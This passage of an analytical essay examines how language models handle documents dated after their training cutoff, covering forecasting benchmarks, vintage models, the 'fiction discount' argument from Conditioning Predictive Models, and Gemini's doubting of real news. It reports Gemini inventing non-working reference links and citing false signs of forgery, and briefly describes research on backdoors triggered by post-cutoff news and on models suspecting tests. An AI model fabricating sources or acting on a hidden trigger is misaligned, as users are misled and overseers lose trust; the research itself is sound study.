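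Even so, for all five awards, ChatGPT-4 named the winner more often in a story than in a direct answer. A model that treats a future date as fiction can apparently still use its real knowledge in what it writes.

### Abstracts for the following year

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, built models specifically to write what later authors would write. Where an ordinary language model uses only the words so far, theirs also use all the documents from earlier years:

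> P(next word | words so far, documents from years 1 to i − 1)

where i is the year of the text that the model should produce. They used abstracts of papers on language technology, with 37,816 from 2003 to 2019 for training, those from 2020 for tuning and 5,529 from 2021 for the final test. The underlying model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

A language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Li and Flanigan added a term to each score:

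> score of word w = E·H + B

E is a list of numbers that represents the word w, H represents the text so far, and B is a forecast of how much more or less common w will be in the target year. In the simplest version, a small neural network computes B from the word's frequency in recent years. For example, "pretrain" became much more common in these abstracts after 2018, so the network can forecast a further rise for the next year. A more elaborate version replaces the frequency with a summary of the contexts in which the word appeared each year. Its output strung together fashionable terms that had little connection, so Li and Flanigan added a gate that sets how strongly the forecast applies at each point in the text.

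The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On content words, GPT-2 fine-tuned on all the earlier abstracts had a perplexity of 102.0 for 2021, and the version with the gate reached 82.4. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on only the three most recent years gave 92.1, so leaving out older text was enough to get about half of the gain.

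Researchers in the field also rated 100 generated abstracts from each model without knowing which model had produced them. The share with a new topic rose from 8 percent for the ordinary model to 33 percent for the best one, and the share with a new method rose from 25 to 50 percent. The share with a new research problem stayed at 17 percent. An abstract counted as new if it resembled recent research, which is a lenient standard. One abstract from the best model proposes finding names in text by clustering word embeddings, which the field had used for years before 2021.

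This mostly extrapolates a trend in vocabulary. It makes the text sound somewhat more like next year's papers, but a forecast of how common each word will be can't supply the result of an experiment nobody has run. Li and Flanigan list chance discoveries and new names among the things such a model can't predict. Their results are also weak evidence of what happens when someone asks a chat model for research from a future year.

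### A model that stops at 1930

A prompt that sets an earlier date leaves later knowledge in the model's weights, where it can still affect the answer. Training a model only on old text largely avoids this problem. Researchers who build such models call them vintage language models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe their own, which was the largest they knew of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computing.

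Researchers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature and measured how surprising each was to Talkie, in bits per byte of text. A lower figure means the model predicted the description better. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Fading foresight could explain this curve, but leaked text and wording could also affect it. Some later text slipped through the filters, and Talkie learned about parts of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. That would make events of the 1930s and 1940s less surprising, so part of the later rise may occur only because the leaked text runs out. A description can also be surprising because it uses a word that was rare in 1930, even if the event was easy to foresee. Running the modern twin on the same descriptions would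 help separate these causes.

Levine and colleagues also gave vintage models a programming test. The prompt contained a few example functions in Python, a language from 1991, and the model had 100 attempts to write a new one. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best one, the model wrote a decoder for an example function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward. It did this by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

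This is a modest but clear case of a model using content from after its cutoff. Nothing written by 1930 resembles Python, so Talkie must have picked up what it needed from the examples in its prompt. The test measures the use of new material, which is closer to reading a later document than to forecasting one, so it doesn't show whether Talkie could have assigned a sensible probability to a war breaking out in 1939.

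### Pitfalls of testing on past events

All of these researchers tested forecasters on past events whose outcomes they already knew. This method, known as backtesting, saves months of waiting, but Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which it can make a model seem better at forecasting than it is.

The choice of test questions can reveal the answers when a test includes only questions with known outcomes. For example, someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, gave away their answers in this way. A model that suspects it is being tested and can guess the date could use this clue without knowing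 anything about the events.

Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a similar problem. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80 percent of yes-or-no questions from this dataset.

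Search engines can also reveal information from after the assumed date. Many forecasting systems search for articles published before that date, but publishers update pages without changing the date on them. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize that was announced that October. The ranking of results can reveal later events even when the pages don't mention them. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned articles about American politics, probably because the ranking reflected the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

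A further problem is the score. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

> (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are close to coin flips and 50 about rare events that happen 5 percent of the time. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but cuts the average score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. If the rare events are wars and bank failures, many people would rather have the first forecaster.

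Bold guessing can also produce a high score. Many political and economic questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. A model that treated one result as certain had about an even chance of scoring very well on all of them, while a model that reflected the uncertainty by averaging over both results would score in the middle. With enough models in a test, the top scorer is likely to be one that guessed boldly and was lucky.

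Published claims that models beat top human forecasters on past questions are inconclusive, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses.

### Live questions in 2026

The alternative is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. This rules out memorised answers and most of the leaks above, though lucky guesses and odd scoring can still distort the results. AI systems have improved a lot on these live questions in a short time.

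The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs tournaments in which AI bots answer the same questions as its professional forecasters. In February 2026 it said that the professionals were still ahead but that, on current trends, AI could pass them by mid-2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score of a team of leading bots against a team of professionals for six seasons, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

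| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The last result is a near tie, but the test couldn't have detected a moderate difference. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the 0.26-point gap, which implies a margin of error of about six points in each direction under the usual normal approximation, so either side could be several points better. The ten best bots also did much better as a team than all 274 together, which scored −12.08. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

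On 5 September 2026, an AI system finished first in the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In a field that large, bold guesses can help decide who comes first. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* calls such tournament placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. But its author, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks AI systems are close to human performance.

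The claim that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters comes from ForecastBench. As Epoch AI explains, this benchmark combines questions from prediction markets with questions that software generates from databases, for example on share prices or armed conflict. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, so the models are being compared with forecasts people made two years earlier. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in defending its own superforecasters.

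Dominus (2026) raises a statistical objection in *The copier line*. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its market questions, and a forecaster can simply repeat it. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August 2026, 442 did worse than that price. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no forecaster did better, including the superforecasters. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than staying close to the market price.

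These systems are also quite different from ChatGPT in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system from the company FutureSearch that wraps a commercial model in a program that guides it through a long search for information. Asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, the system read 16 websites within two minutes and answered 7 percent after five minutes. The live results measure a model together with its search tool, so they don't show how far past its cutoff a model can predict events from its weights alone.

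Forecasting scores give some evidence of how models treat documents from after their cutoff. Much of what a forecasting system reads about a current question must be newer than its model's training data. A system that dismissed those pages as fiction would probably forecast badly, so the good scores suggest that the leading systems mostly treat them as real. This inference applies to pages that the system found with its own search tool. A model has much less reason to believe the AI Audit Act when a user pastes it into a prompt.

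A model that makes good ordinary forecasts may still make poor conditional ones, which require it to assume that one event happens and estimate how likely another then is. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought that models were still behind the best humans. A future-dated document requires the same kind of reasoning. To advise the Canadian start-up, GPT-4o has to assume that the audit law passed and judge what would follow, including how likely the government is to postpone it before April 2027. ChatGPT-4 had a similar task when its prompt included information about the war in Ukraine, and its forecasts got worse.

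## The argument that a model will read future-dated text as fiction

Before GPT-4o can work out what would follow from the audit law, it has to settle how much weight to give the news item that reports it. According to one argument it will give the item very little, because it will take it for fiction. The argument has three premises:

1. A model can tell that a text is later than its training data.
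2. In the training data, nearly all text with such late dates was fiction, forecast or error.
3. A model infers what kind of source a text comes from, and continues the text accordingly.

If all of this is true, GPT-4o should group an item dated October 2025 with novels and scenarios, and rely on it less than on the same item dated 2022. A "fiction discount" is this reduction in how much a model relies on a document because it judges the document to be invented.

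Much of the reasoning comes from Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), whose paper *Conditioning Predictive Models* is about how people might safely use a language model that only predicts text. They considered having the model write the AI safety research of 2050, which works only if the model treats that date as real.

### Recognising late text

A model needs little skill to recognise that a document was written after its training cutoff when the document states its date. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that base models switch verb tense near their cutoff year, but the OLMo 2 models did much worse when a sentence described an event without giving its year.

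Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* that models can distinguish past events from future ones. They tested this by prompting the models and by using probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, or internal numbers. The probes reached 90 percent accuracy. The researchers also trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, and used news from after the cutoff as the trigger.

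The 90 percent figure shows that the activations differ between past and future events, but not what the difference represents. The model has also never read about the future events, so a probe that responded only to unfamiliarity could score just as well.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) gives some support to the idea that probes can read dates. It found that linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, could recover information about time almost as well as more complex probes. But a model can only encode a date that it has learned or can work out, so a probe may find no date for an unknown event with no date attached.

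Unfamiliar words can also set later text apart when it carries no date. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) describes a series of models whose training data ends at different times, and measures how surprising the word "COVID-19" is to each model with no text before it. The word was very surprising to the models with data from before the pandemic and hardly surprising to the later ones. A classifier could therefore sort many headlines from 2019 and 2020 correctly just by detecting new words.

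A language model can also compress text, because text it predicts well takes fewer bits to store. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) compared two Meta models with different cutoffs, LLaMA and Llama 2, on the same dated text. They compressed text from October 2017 to January 2020 about equally well. After LLaMA's cutoff its compression got much worse, while Llama 2's held steady until its own cutoff in September 2022 and then also worsened sharply. Since the text was the same, the gap between them must come from the models and not from later text being harder in general. But on Wikipedia text, Llama 2's compression declined only gradually, with no such break at its cutoff.

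Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a longer test. They trained a model called TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, then measured its surprise at 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025:

> surprise = −log₂ P(text) / length of the text in bytes

Surprise at the event descriptions rose around the cutoff for TypewriterLM and other models trained on old text, but stayed about level for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data covers most of these events. Each scored text included both a description of the event and its year, so the rise may reflect the unfamiliar event, the late date, or both. Scoring each description again with an earlier year would help separate the two effects.

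The rise also began shortly before the cutoff. Cheng and colleagues similarly warn that an effective cutoff is a spread of dates, because a model doesn't always fit one month's version of a source clearly better than those from nearby months. A model may therefore have only a gradual signal that text is near or past its cutoff. This matters for a document dated two months after the cutoff but not much for one dated two years after.

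A text's style is another clue to its period. Luo and colleagues used a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending to an everyday scene. They removed the scenes that needed knowledge from after 1800, which barely changed most models' accuracy. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the remaining scenes in older prose, for example replacing cookies with biscuits baking at the hearth. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 percent, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36 to 40 percent. A probe might also detect style, though English changes little in the two years between GPT-4o's cutoff and the audit item.

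Two controls would show what a probe detects. The first gives it obscure or invented events set well before the cutoff, like those in the attic diary from 1890. If the probe labels them as future events, it is probably detecting unfamiliarity. The second changes only the date of an old article.

The difference matters because most unfamiliar text isn't fiction. A model may never have seen a particular local news story, minor sports result or private letter, but most of these are true. If a model can tell only that a text is new to it, it has no particular reason to think someone made it up, and it would need to use the date to infer that.

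### Late dates in the training text

A text dated October 2025 in GPT-4o's training data could be fiction, a forecast, or a page with 2025 mistyped for 2015. Genuine magazines and academic journals also often appear before the date printed on the issue, but usually by weeks or months, not two years. The premise is therefore plausible for the audit item and weaker for a document dated just after the cutoff.

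The argument is still a guess about proportions, since Hubinger and colleagues don't count future-dated texts. A count would also have to separate documents that bear a future date from the much larger number that only mention one.

Errors are a problem for the argument because they can put real later text into the training data. The clearest examples come from models trained on old text. Levine and colleagues note that a modern document may have the wrong date in its records, or an old book may have a later introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues found a related problem in their largest source, a collection of scanned library books. For a journal, the recorded date may be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as text from before 1913. They traced two facts that their model shouldn't have learned, the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights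 Act of 1964, to volumes of this kind.

A model trained on such volumes has seen genuine text from beyond its supposed cutoff, which gives it a reason, though probably a very small one, to take late text as real. Even when Luo and colleagues marked answers leniently, no version of TypewriterLM correctly answered more than 0.6 percent of the questions about later events, while the two versions trained to follow instructions correctly answered about 20 percent of those about earlier events.

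### Cameras and the counterfactual present

The third premise is that a language model is a predictor with some picture of the world and of how the world produces text. Hubinger and colleagues list this as one of many possibilities; others include a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent with aims of its own. They consider the predictor view plausible for the models of the time and assume it in most of their paper.

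They explain it with an example from earlier work by Christiano and colleagues. A camera watches a diamond in a vault, and an AI system predicts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the footage can look the same as before. The prediction is about the footage, so it doesn't reveal whether the diamond is still there.

For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turned the world into training text. People write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, and software collects it, filters it and splits it into tokens. Conditioning the model means giving it a prompt, after which it predicts what would come next if that text had passed through the camera. A user can condition the model on the existence of a text reporting that Canada passed an audit law, but not on the fact itself.

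A good predictor then has to consider where the text might have come from:

> P(next text | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(next text | prompt, source)

The sum covers every kind of source that could have produced the prompt, such as a news agency, a novelist or someone testing a model. If the model assigns a 90 percent probability to the source being a novelist, most of its continuations should be ones a novelist might write.

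A model's inferences from a text depend on the information it already has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model reading that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little information about him, it may infer that he wanted to go home to his family. If it has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, that explanation doesn't fit, and it may infer that there was an earthquake. They also give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. If the game was played in 1990, the players were probably exceptional humans, but if it was played in 2022, one of them was almost certainly a computer.

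In the audit item, GPT-4o's prediction depends on how a page dated October 2025 could have reached a collection that ended in October 2023. The collection may have continued for longer than the training data indicated, in which case the model predicts a future world. Or someone may have written the page by October 2023 and given it a later date. The model then predicts what Hubinger and colleagues call a counterfactual present, a version of the world at the cutoff in which this text happens to exist, and fiction is a very likely source of the page.

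Their best guess was that models mostly simulated counterfactual presents, though they added that direct evidence is hard to get without good tools for interpreting a model's internals. One informal sign was that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for its own present, even when explicitly told to write from a future date.

They also found a case in which a hint about the source changed the output. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote that there is no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report:" before the heading, naming a research group that works on the problem, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. This fits the idea that a model adjusts to the apparent source, but it is only one pair of samples, and OpenAI had also trained the model on human feedback. An earlier draft of the paper used a future date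 instead of the group's name. The researchers removed that example because further tests convinced them that the effect of the date "wasn't clearly real".

Even if a model infers that the audit item is fiction, it won't necessarily discount it. A pure predictor that takes the item for part of a novel will continue the novel, and companies in the novel will hire auditors. The details it adds will be ones that an author in 2023 might imagine, but the law will still apply in the story. The model will discount the item only if it answers from outside the story. A chat model normally does this, because post-training teaches it to speak as an assistant advising a real start-up. The argument therefore also assumes that post-trained models first judge the item as a predictor would and then use that judgement in their advice.

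Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why a model might expect later data. Training text comes from many years, so another year of text could be a natural extension. Developers sometimes train a model on older text and then on newer text, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3 Ultra. And a model should be at least a little unsure when its training text ends, since ordinary text doesn't include that date.

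Much therefore depends on what kind of camera a model has learned. If the camera collects web pages with no fixed end, a page dated 2025 was collected in 2025. But the page must be older than its date if the camera stopped in October 2023. Both versions fit the training text equally well, since that text contains no pages from 2025.

### Asking models whether an article is real

Hubinger and colleagues tested this by giving text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family, excerpts from newspaper articles with various dates and having it classify each as authentic or not. It often classified an article as inauthentic when the date was after 2022, even if it had classified the same article as authentic with an earlier date. This happened even with articles that contained no obvious clue to their year.

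Changing only the date separates the effect of a late date from that of unfamiliar content, so the date itself had some effect on this model. But the effect was erratic, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when the date was changed to 2100. It also missed plain contradictions, accepting an article about the Democrats' success in midterm elections in odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and one about snow in New York in July.

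If the model had compared each date with its own cutoff, 2100 should have looked at least as suspicious as 2050. The pattern could instead come from loose associations with particular numbers. Hubinger and colleagues report no counts, so we can't tell how often the date changed the verdict. They "weakly believe" that GPT-3.5 takes text about the future for fiction, and say that the question needs more study.

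A model could also answer "inauthentic" because it treats the text as a forgery, a misdated document or a test rather than as fiction. And text-davinci-002 had been trained to follow instructions, so its answers may not show what a pure predictor would infer.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked much newer models a similar question in *One Fabrication Is Enough*. They built 195 sets of five news passages, each set containing one fabricated article and four genuine passages from after the models' cutoffs. They showed a model one passage at a time, stated the current date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated. The table gives the share of passages that each model called fabricated.

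| Model | Genuine passages | Fabricated passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 | 42% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 20% | 92% |
| All four | 46% | 98% |

A model that treated every document dated after its training cutoff as invented would have labelled nearly every passage fabricated, and none of the four models did. They must have used something besides the date, such as an article's style or how likely its story was. But they also labelled a large share of the real news as fabricated. Because genuine passages outnumbered fabricated ones four to one, about two thirds of the passages the models labelled fabricated were genuine.

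The test has no passages from before the cutoff, so it can't show how much of the 46 percent comes from the date. A model might also call older news fabricated fairly often if it had never read that news and the question suggested it could be fabricated. The wording of the task did matter. When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Apparently the models could rank the passages by how genuine they seemed, but were too ready to call a passage fabricated when they judged it alone.

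The same study also gives reason to doubt that models disbelieve an article when they aren't asked whether it is authentic. Three of the four models wrote forecasts and explained their reasoning, from prompts that included a fabricated article. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the three, then read all the explanations and judged that only 4 to 6 percent questioned whether the invented event was real. A model could give an article less weight without mentioning it, but the low rate is still evidence against the idea that models automatically classify future-dated text as fiction.

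### Three documents that agree

Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving a model more evidence when it might read a text as fiction. Their example is a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious work or an April Fools' joke. The user could add further observations, which they call "getting more cameras", such as the same post on several different days, a detailed technical analysis of it, and news articles about it. They expect this to mostly solve the problem of fiction.

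A made-up example shows how well it should work for the audit law. Suppose a model starts with these probabilities for a document dated two years after its cutoff:

- real text from that date: 0.02
- fiction or a scenario: 0.90
- a prompt or test made for the model: 0.08

The user now adds three supporting documents, perhaps a government press release, a law firm's note to clients and a report in a trade paper. We assume that each document is five times as likely to appear if the law is real as if the item is fiction, because few fiction writers produce such documents. We assume the same ratio for a test compared with fiction, because someone testing a model can write all three in an hour.

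Bayes' rule says to multiply each starting probability by how likely the evidence is under that reading, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. Only the ratios matter, so fiction can keep a factor of 1 while the other two readings get 5 × 5 × 5 = 125:

> real: 0.02 × 125 = 2.5
> fiction: 0.90 × 1 = 0.9
> test prompt: 0.08 × 125 = 10

The total is 13.4, which gives about 19 percent for real, 7 percent for fiction and 75 percent for a test. The table shows how the probabilities change with each document.

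| Supporting documents | Real | Fiction | Test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 90% | 8% |
| 1 | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| 2 | 15% | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 19% | 7% | 75% |

The documents make the fiction reading unlikely, but most of the probability it loses goes to the test reading. Adding more of them hardly helps, because each one multiplies "real" and "test" by the same number. The test reading stays four times as likely as the real one, so the probability that the law is real can never exceed 20 percent. To raise it further, the user needs evidence that is more likely if the law is real than if someone is testing the model. After the three documents, one piece of evidence about 4.4 times as likely under "real" as under either alternative would raise the probability that the law is real to one half.

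Hubinger and colleagues expect the same difficulty. If an observation is unlikely enough, a model may conclude that someone wrote it as a prompt "to extract counterfactual predictions". They doubt that users can always hide that a prompt is fabricated, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. One example is the pair of prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A computer can quickly check two proposed factors by multiplying them, but a forger can't find them. If a forger leaves out whatever is hard to fake, the omission may also reveal that the prompt is fabricated.

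A model that recognises a prompt may still treat its contents as true when it answers. Hubinger and colleagues describe two habits a model could learn. It could predict how the prompt would continue, for instance by adding more invented documents about the audit law, or it could recognise the prompt and still predict what would follow if the text were real. They are unsure which habit training produces, but find the second at least quite plausible. They also expect developers to deal with the first, because a model that only makes prompts longer is of little use. The 75 percent in the example is therefore a probability about where the documents came from, and doesn't by itself show what the model would tell the start-up.

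The calculation also assumes that each document adds new evidence. If the law firm's note and the trade report only copy the press release, the model learns little from them and should stay near the row for one document, with fiction still at 64 percent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculates exact values for a simple case in which each report is right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, about 1.7 if the correlation between the errors is 0.3, about 1.3 if it is 0.6, and exactly one if the reports are copies.

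Real models don't reliably make this correction. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrases of one document could persuade models more than distinct supporting documents did. Software that screens for copies may not help much, since *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that embedding models, which score how similar two texts are, rate independent reports of an event as almost as close to the original report as rewrites of that report are. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing confirms the message came from that source. So three fabricated documents with official letterheads might convince a real model more than they would convince an ideal reasoner, who would consider that one person could have written all three.

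The starting probabilities affect the result most, and they are not based on any measurement. A value of 0.02 for "real" makes sense for a predictor that expects only text from its training collection. But people use a chat assistant after its cutoff and give it new documents every day. If it has learned this, it might start at 0.60 for real, 0.30 for fiction and 0.10 for a test. The same three documents would then raise "real" to about 85 percent and the test reading to 14 percent, leaving almost nothing for fiction. Post-training could teach a model to expect later documents, but it could also teach it not to, and there is some evidence that it has made models reject real news.

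## Real news that models took for invention

Zhang and Stadie asked four models whether news passages were fabricated, and the models said yes for almost half of the genuine ones. Since 2025, users have also seen models doubt real news when nobody had raised the question, and most of the documented cases involve Google's Gemini. Often the model doubts the date in its prompt as well as the news. Date disbelief means doubt of this kind that the model states in its reasoning or its answer. Google DeepMind has since run experiments on where one model's date disbelief comes from.

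### Gemini 3 and its early users

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, got access to Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. According to an account in BusinessGhana, the model kept giving the year as 2024. When Karpathy gave it news articles, images and search results from 2025, it replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and described "dead giveaways" in the images.

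Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. The search results he had shown it earlier were screenshots, according to Storyboard18. With the tool on, the model confirmed the headlines he had shown it, including one about a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and wrote that its "internal clock was wrong". Gemini 3 thus accepted news from a tool that it had rejected from a user.

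An ideal reasoner might do something similar. In the audit law example, extra documents from the user couldn't rule out a test, but search results are harder for a user to fake. However, if the images were genuine, the supposed giveaways the model cited weren't signs of forgery, so it gave bad reasons for its doubt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports something comparable in a security evaluation, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for calling a real person simulated.

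A post on the forum LessWrong, also from November 2025, reported that Gemini 3 treated nonfiction as fiction. In this case the user wasn't trying to convince the model of anything.

### Four ordinary questions

A model may take real news for invention even when it can search the web. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, put four queries to Gemini 3 Pro on 12 February 2026 and published parts of its reasoning in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026). In that reasoning, the model treated the search results, or the year itself, as unreal.

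| Query | What the reasoning made of the results or the date |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | "alternate reality or satire" |
| Which LLMs are at the frontier? | "fictional projections" |
| Did the vice president host an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House? | "almost certainly simulated", and probably a test |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | a request for predictions, a fictional setting, a testing mode or a wrong system clock |

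The answers were mostly reasonable. Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth as head of the Department of War. Its reasoning about *The Charlie Kirk Show* included a plan to treat the search results as "current reality" and add a disclaimer only if necessary. Kaufman mainly complains that the model uses a lot of time and tokens building hypothetical scenarios before it answers.

In these cases, what a model wrote about a document could differ from how it used the document. Gemini's answer about the Department of War suggested that it accepted the news, although its reasoning suggested otherwise. Disbelief could still damage an answer. In the reasoning for the question about surprising events, the model treated the question as a request for a forecast "framed as 'current news'". A model that followed this plan would present predictions to the user as news.

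The prompt also stated the current date, 12 February 2026, and in its reasoning about the vice president, the model took this as evidence that somebody was testing it. Stating the date is the usual remedy for a model that assumes the wrong year, but here it seems to have added to the suspicion.

The reasoning also described a second Trump term, with JD Vance as vice president, as a sign of an alternate reality. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff of Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family. If Gemini 3 Pro has the same cutoff, its training data should contain reports of Trump's election win in November 2024, though coverage of those last months may be thin, as it is for other models. A model can apparently mistake a real event for invention even if it happened shortly before the model's stated cutoff.

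Kaufman also used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 but singled out Gemini for this problem. He doesn't report running the four queries on the other two models. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Opus 4.6 learned from data up to August 2025, six months before Kaufman's queries. For Gemini, the gap was about thirteen months. Opus 4.6 would have seen plenty of text about Trump's second term, which would favour it in a comparison, so some of the difference between the models may come from their cutoffs.

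### Complaints on the developer forum

The behaviour is older than Gemini 3. In April 2025, users of Google's developer forum complained about it in a thread called *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. One wrote that the models either insisted 2025 was in the future or treated anything newer than their knowledge as a typo or mistake. Another said the model had the date right a few days earlier. A released model's weights normally stay the same from day to day, so the change probably came from the text around the conversation, such as a system prompt that no longer included the date, though it could also be chance.

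A model that dismisses a future date as a typo or a mistake still accepts the document as real, which it doesn't do when it calls the document fiction or a test. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul describes giving Gemini a picture of a computer log with a date in 2026. Gemini concluded that the log contained a bug, so anyone who trusted its answer would have looked for an error that didn't exist.

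*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes another user's experience with Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Gemini offered to add references for some statements about a war, but it made up the links and none of them worked. It then wrote that it had treated 2026 as the future. The Gemini website gave the same user several current links. The user suspected that the coding model had been trained differently, but the website may have searched the web when the coding tool didn't.

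None of these reports has a denominator, since people don't post about the times when a model accepts the date. Advice from the developer is better evidence that the problem was common. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for developers, recommends three additions to the system prompt of Gemini 3 Flash:

- a reminder to use the current date in search queries, ending "Remember it is 2026 this year"
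- the sentence "Your knowledge cutoff date is January 2025"
- an instruction to rely only on the facts in the documents supplied

The guide still contained this advice in July 2026, eighteen months after the stated cutoff. However, the date reminder mainly addresses a model that searches for news from the wrong year. A model can assume an old year by default and still accept a newer one when a document mentions it, so the guide is stronger evidence of a wrong default than of disbelief. The instruction to rely on the documents could hide disbelief without removing it, because a model that follows it would summarise the audit law without objecting even if it would otherwise have treated the law as invented.

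### Google DeepMind's study of date confusion

The most careful work on the causes is a 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team. The team calls the behaviour "date confusion" and defines it as scepticism, in Gemini's thoughts or output, that the year really is 2026. To measure it, the researchers wrote 800 prompts that ask the model to summarise documents dated 2026. A second model flags each response that contains such scepticism, and the score is the percentage flagged.

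The task doesn't require the model to judge whether a document is authentic. Given a version of the audit item dated 2026, the model could summarise it well and still count as confused because it wrote in its reasoning that 2026 hadn't arrived yet.

The sample answers for supervised fine-tuning often come from another model, called the teacher. If the finished model behaves badly, an obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show the behaviour. The researchers found that this often works surprisingly poorly. Date confusion was one of their three test cases, along with blackmail in a contrived scenario and expressions of negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong.

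Gemini 3 Flash showed date confusion after its normal fine-tuning, while Olmo 3, an open model, didn't show it after its own. The two models differ in their pretraining, in their fine-tuning prompts and in the answers to those prompts. To separate these causes, the researchers took the base version of Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned the base model on four sets of data with the same prompts but different answers:

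- the answers from Olmo 3's own training data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written
- answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro
- answers from Kimi K2.5
- answers from GLM 5.1

The model showed date confusion when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when trained on the original Olmo answers. The scores of models trained on Kimi's, GLM's and Gemini's answers broadly followed those of their teachers, although each student scored lower than its teacher. The behaviour therefore doesn't require prompts from Google's own fine-tuning data. A developer who trains a model on answers from another company's model could also pass on that model's disbelief about dates.

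### Swapping answers and deleting prompts

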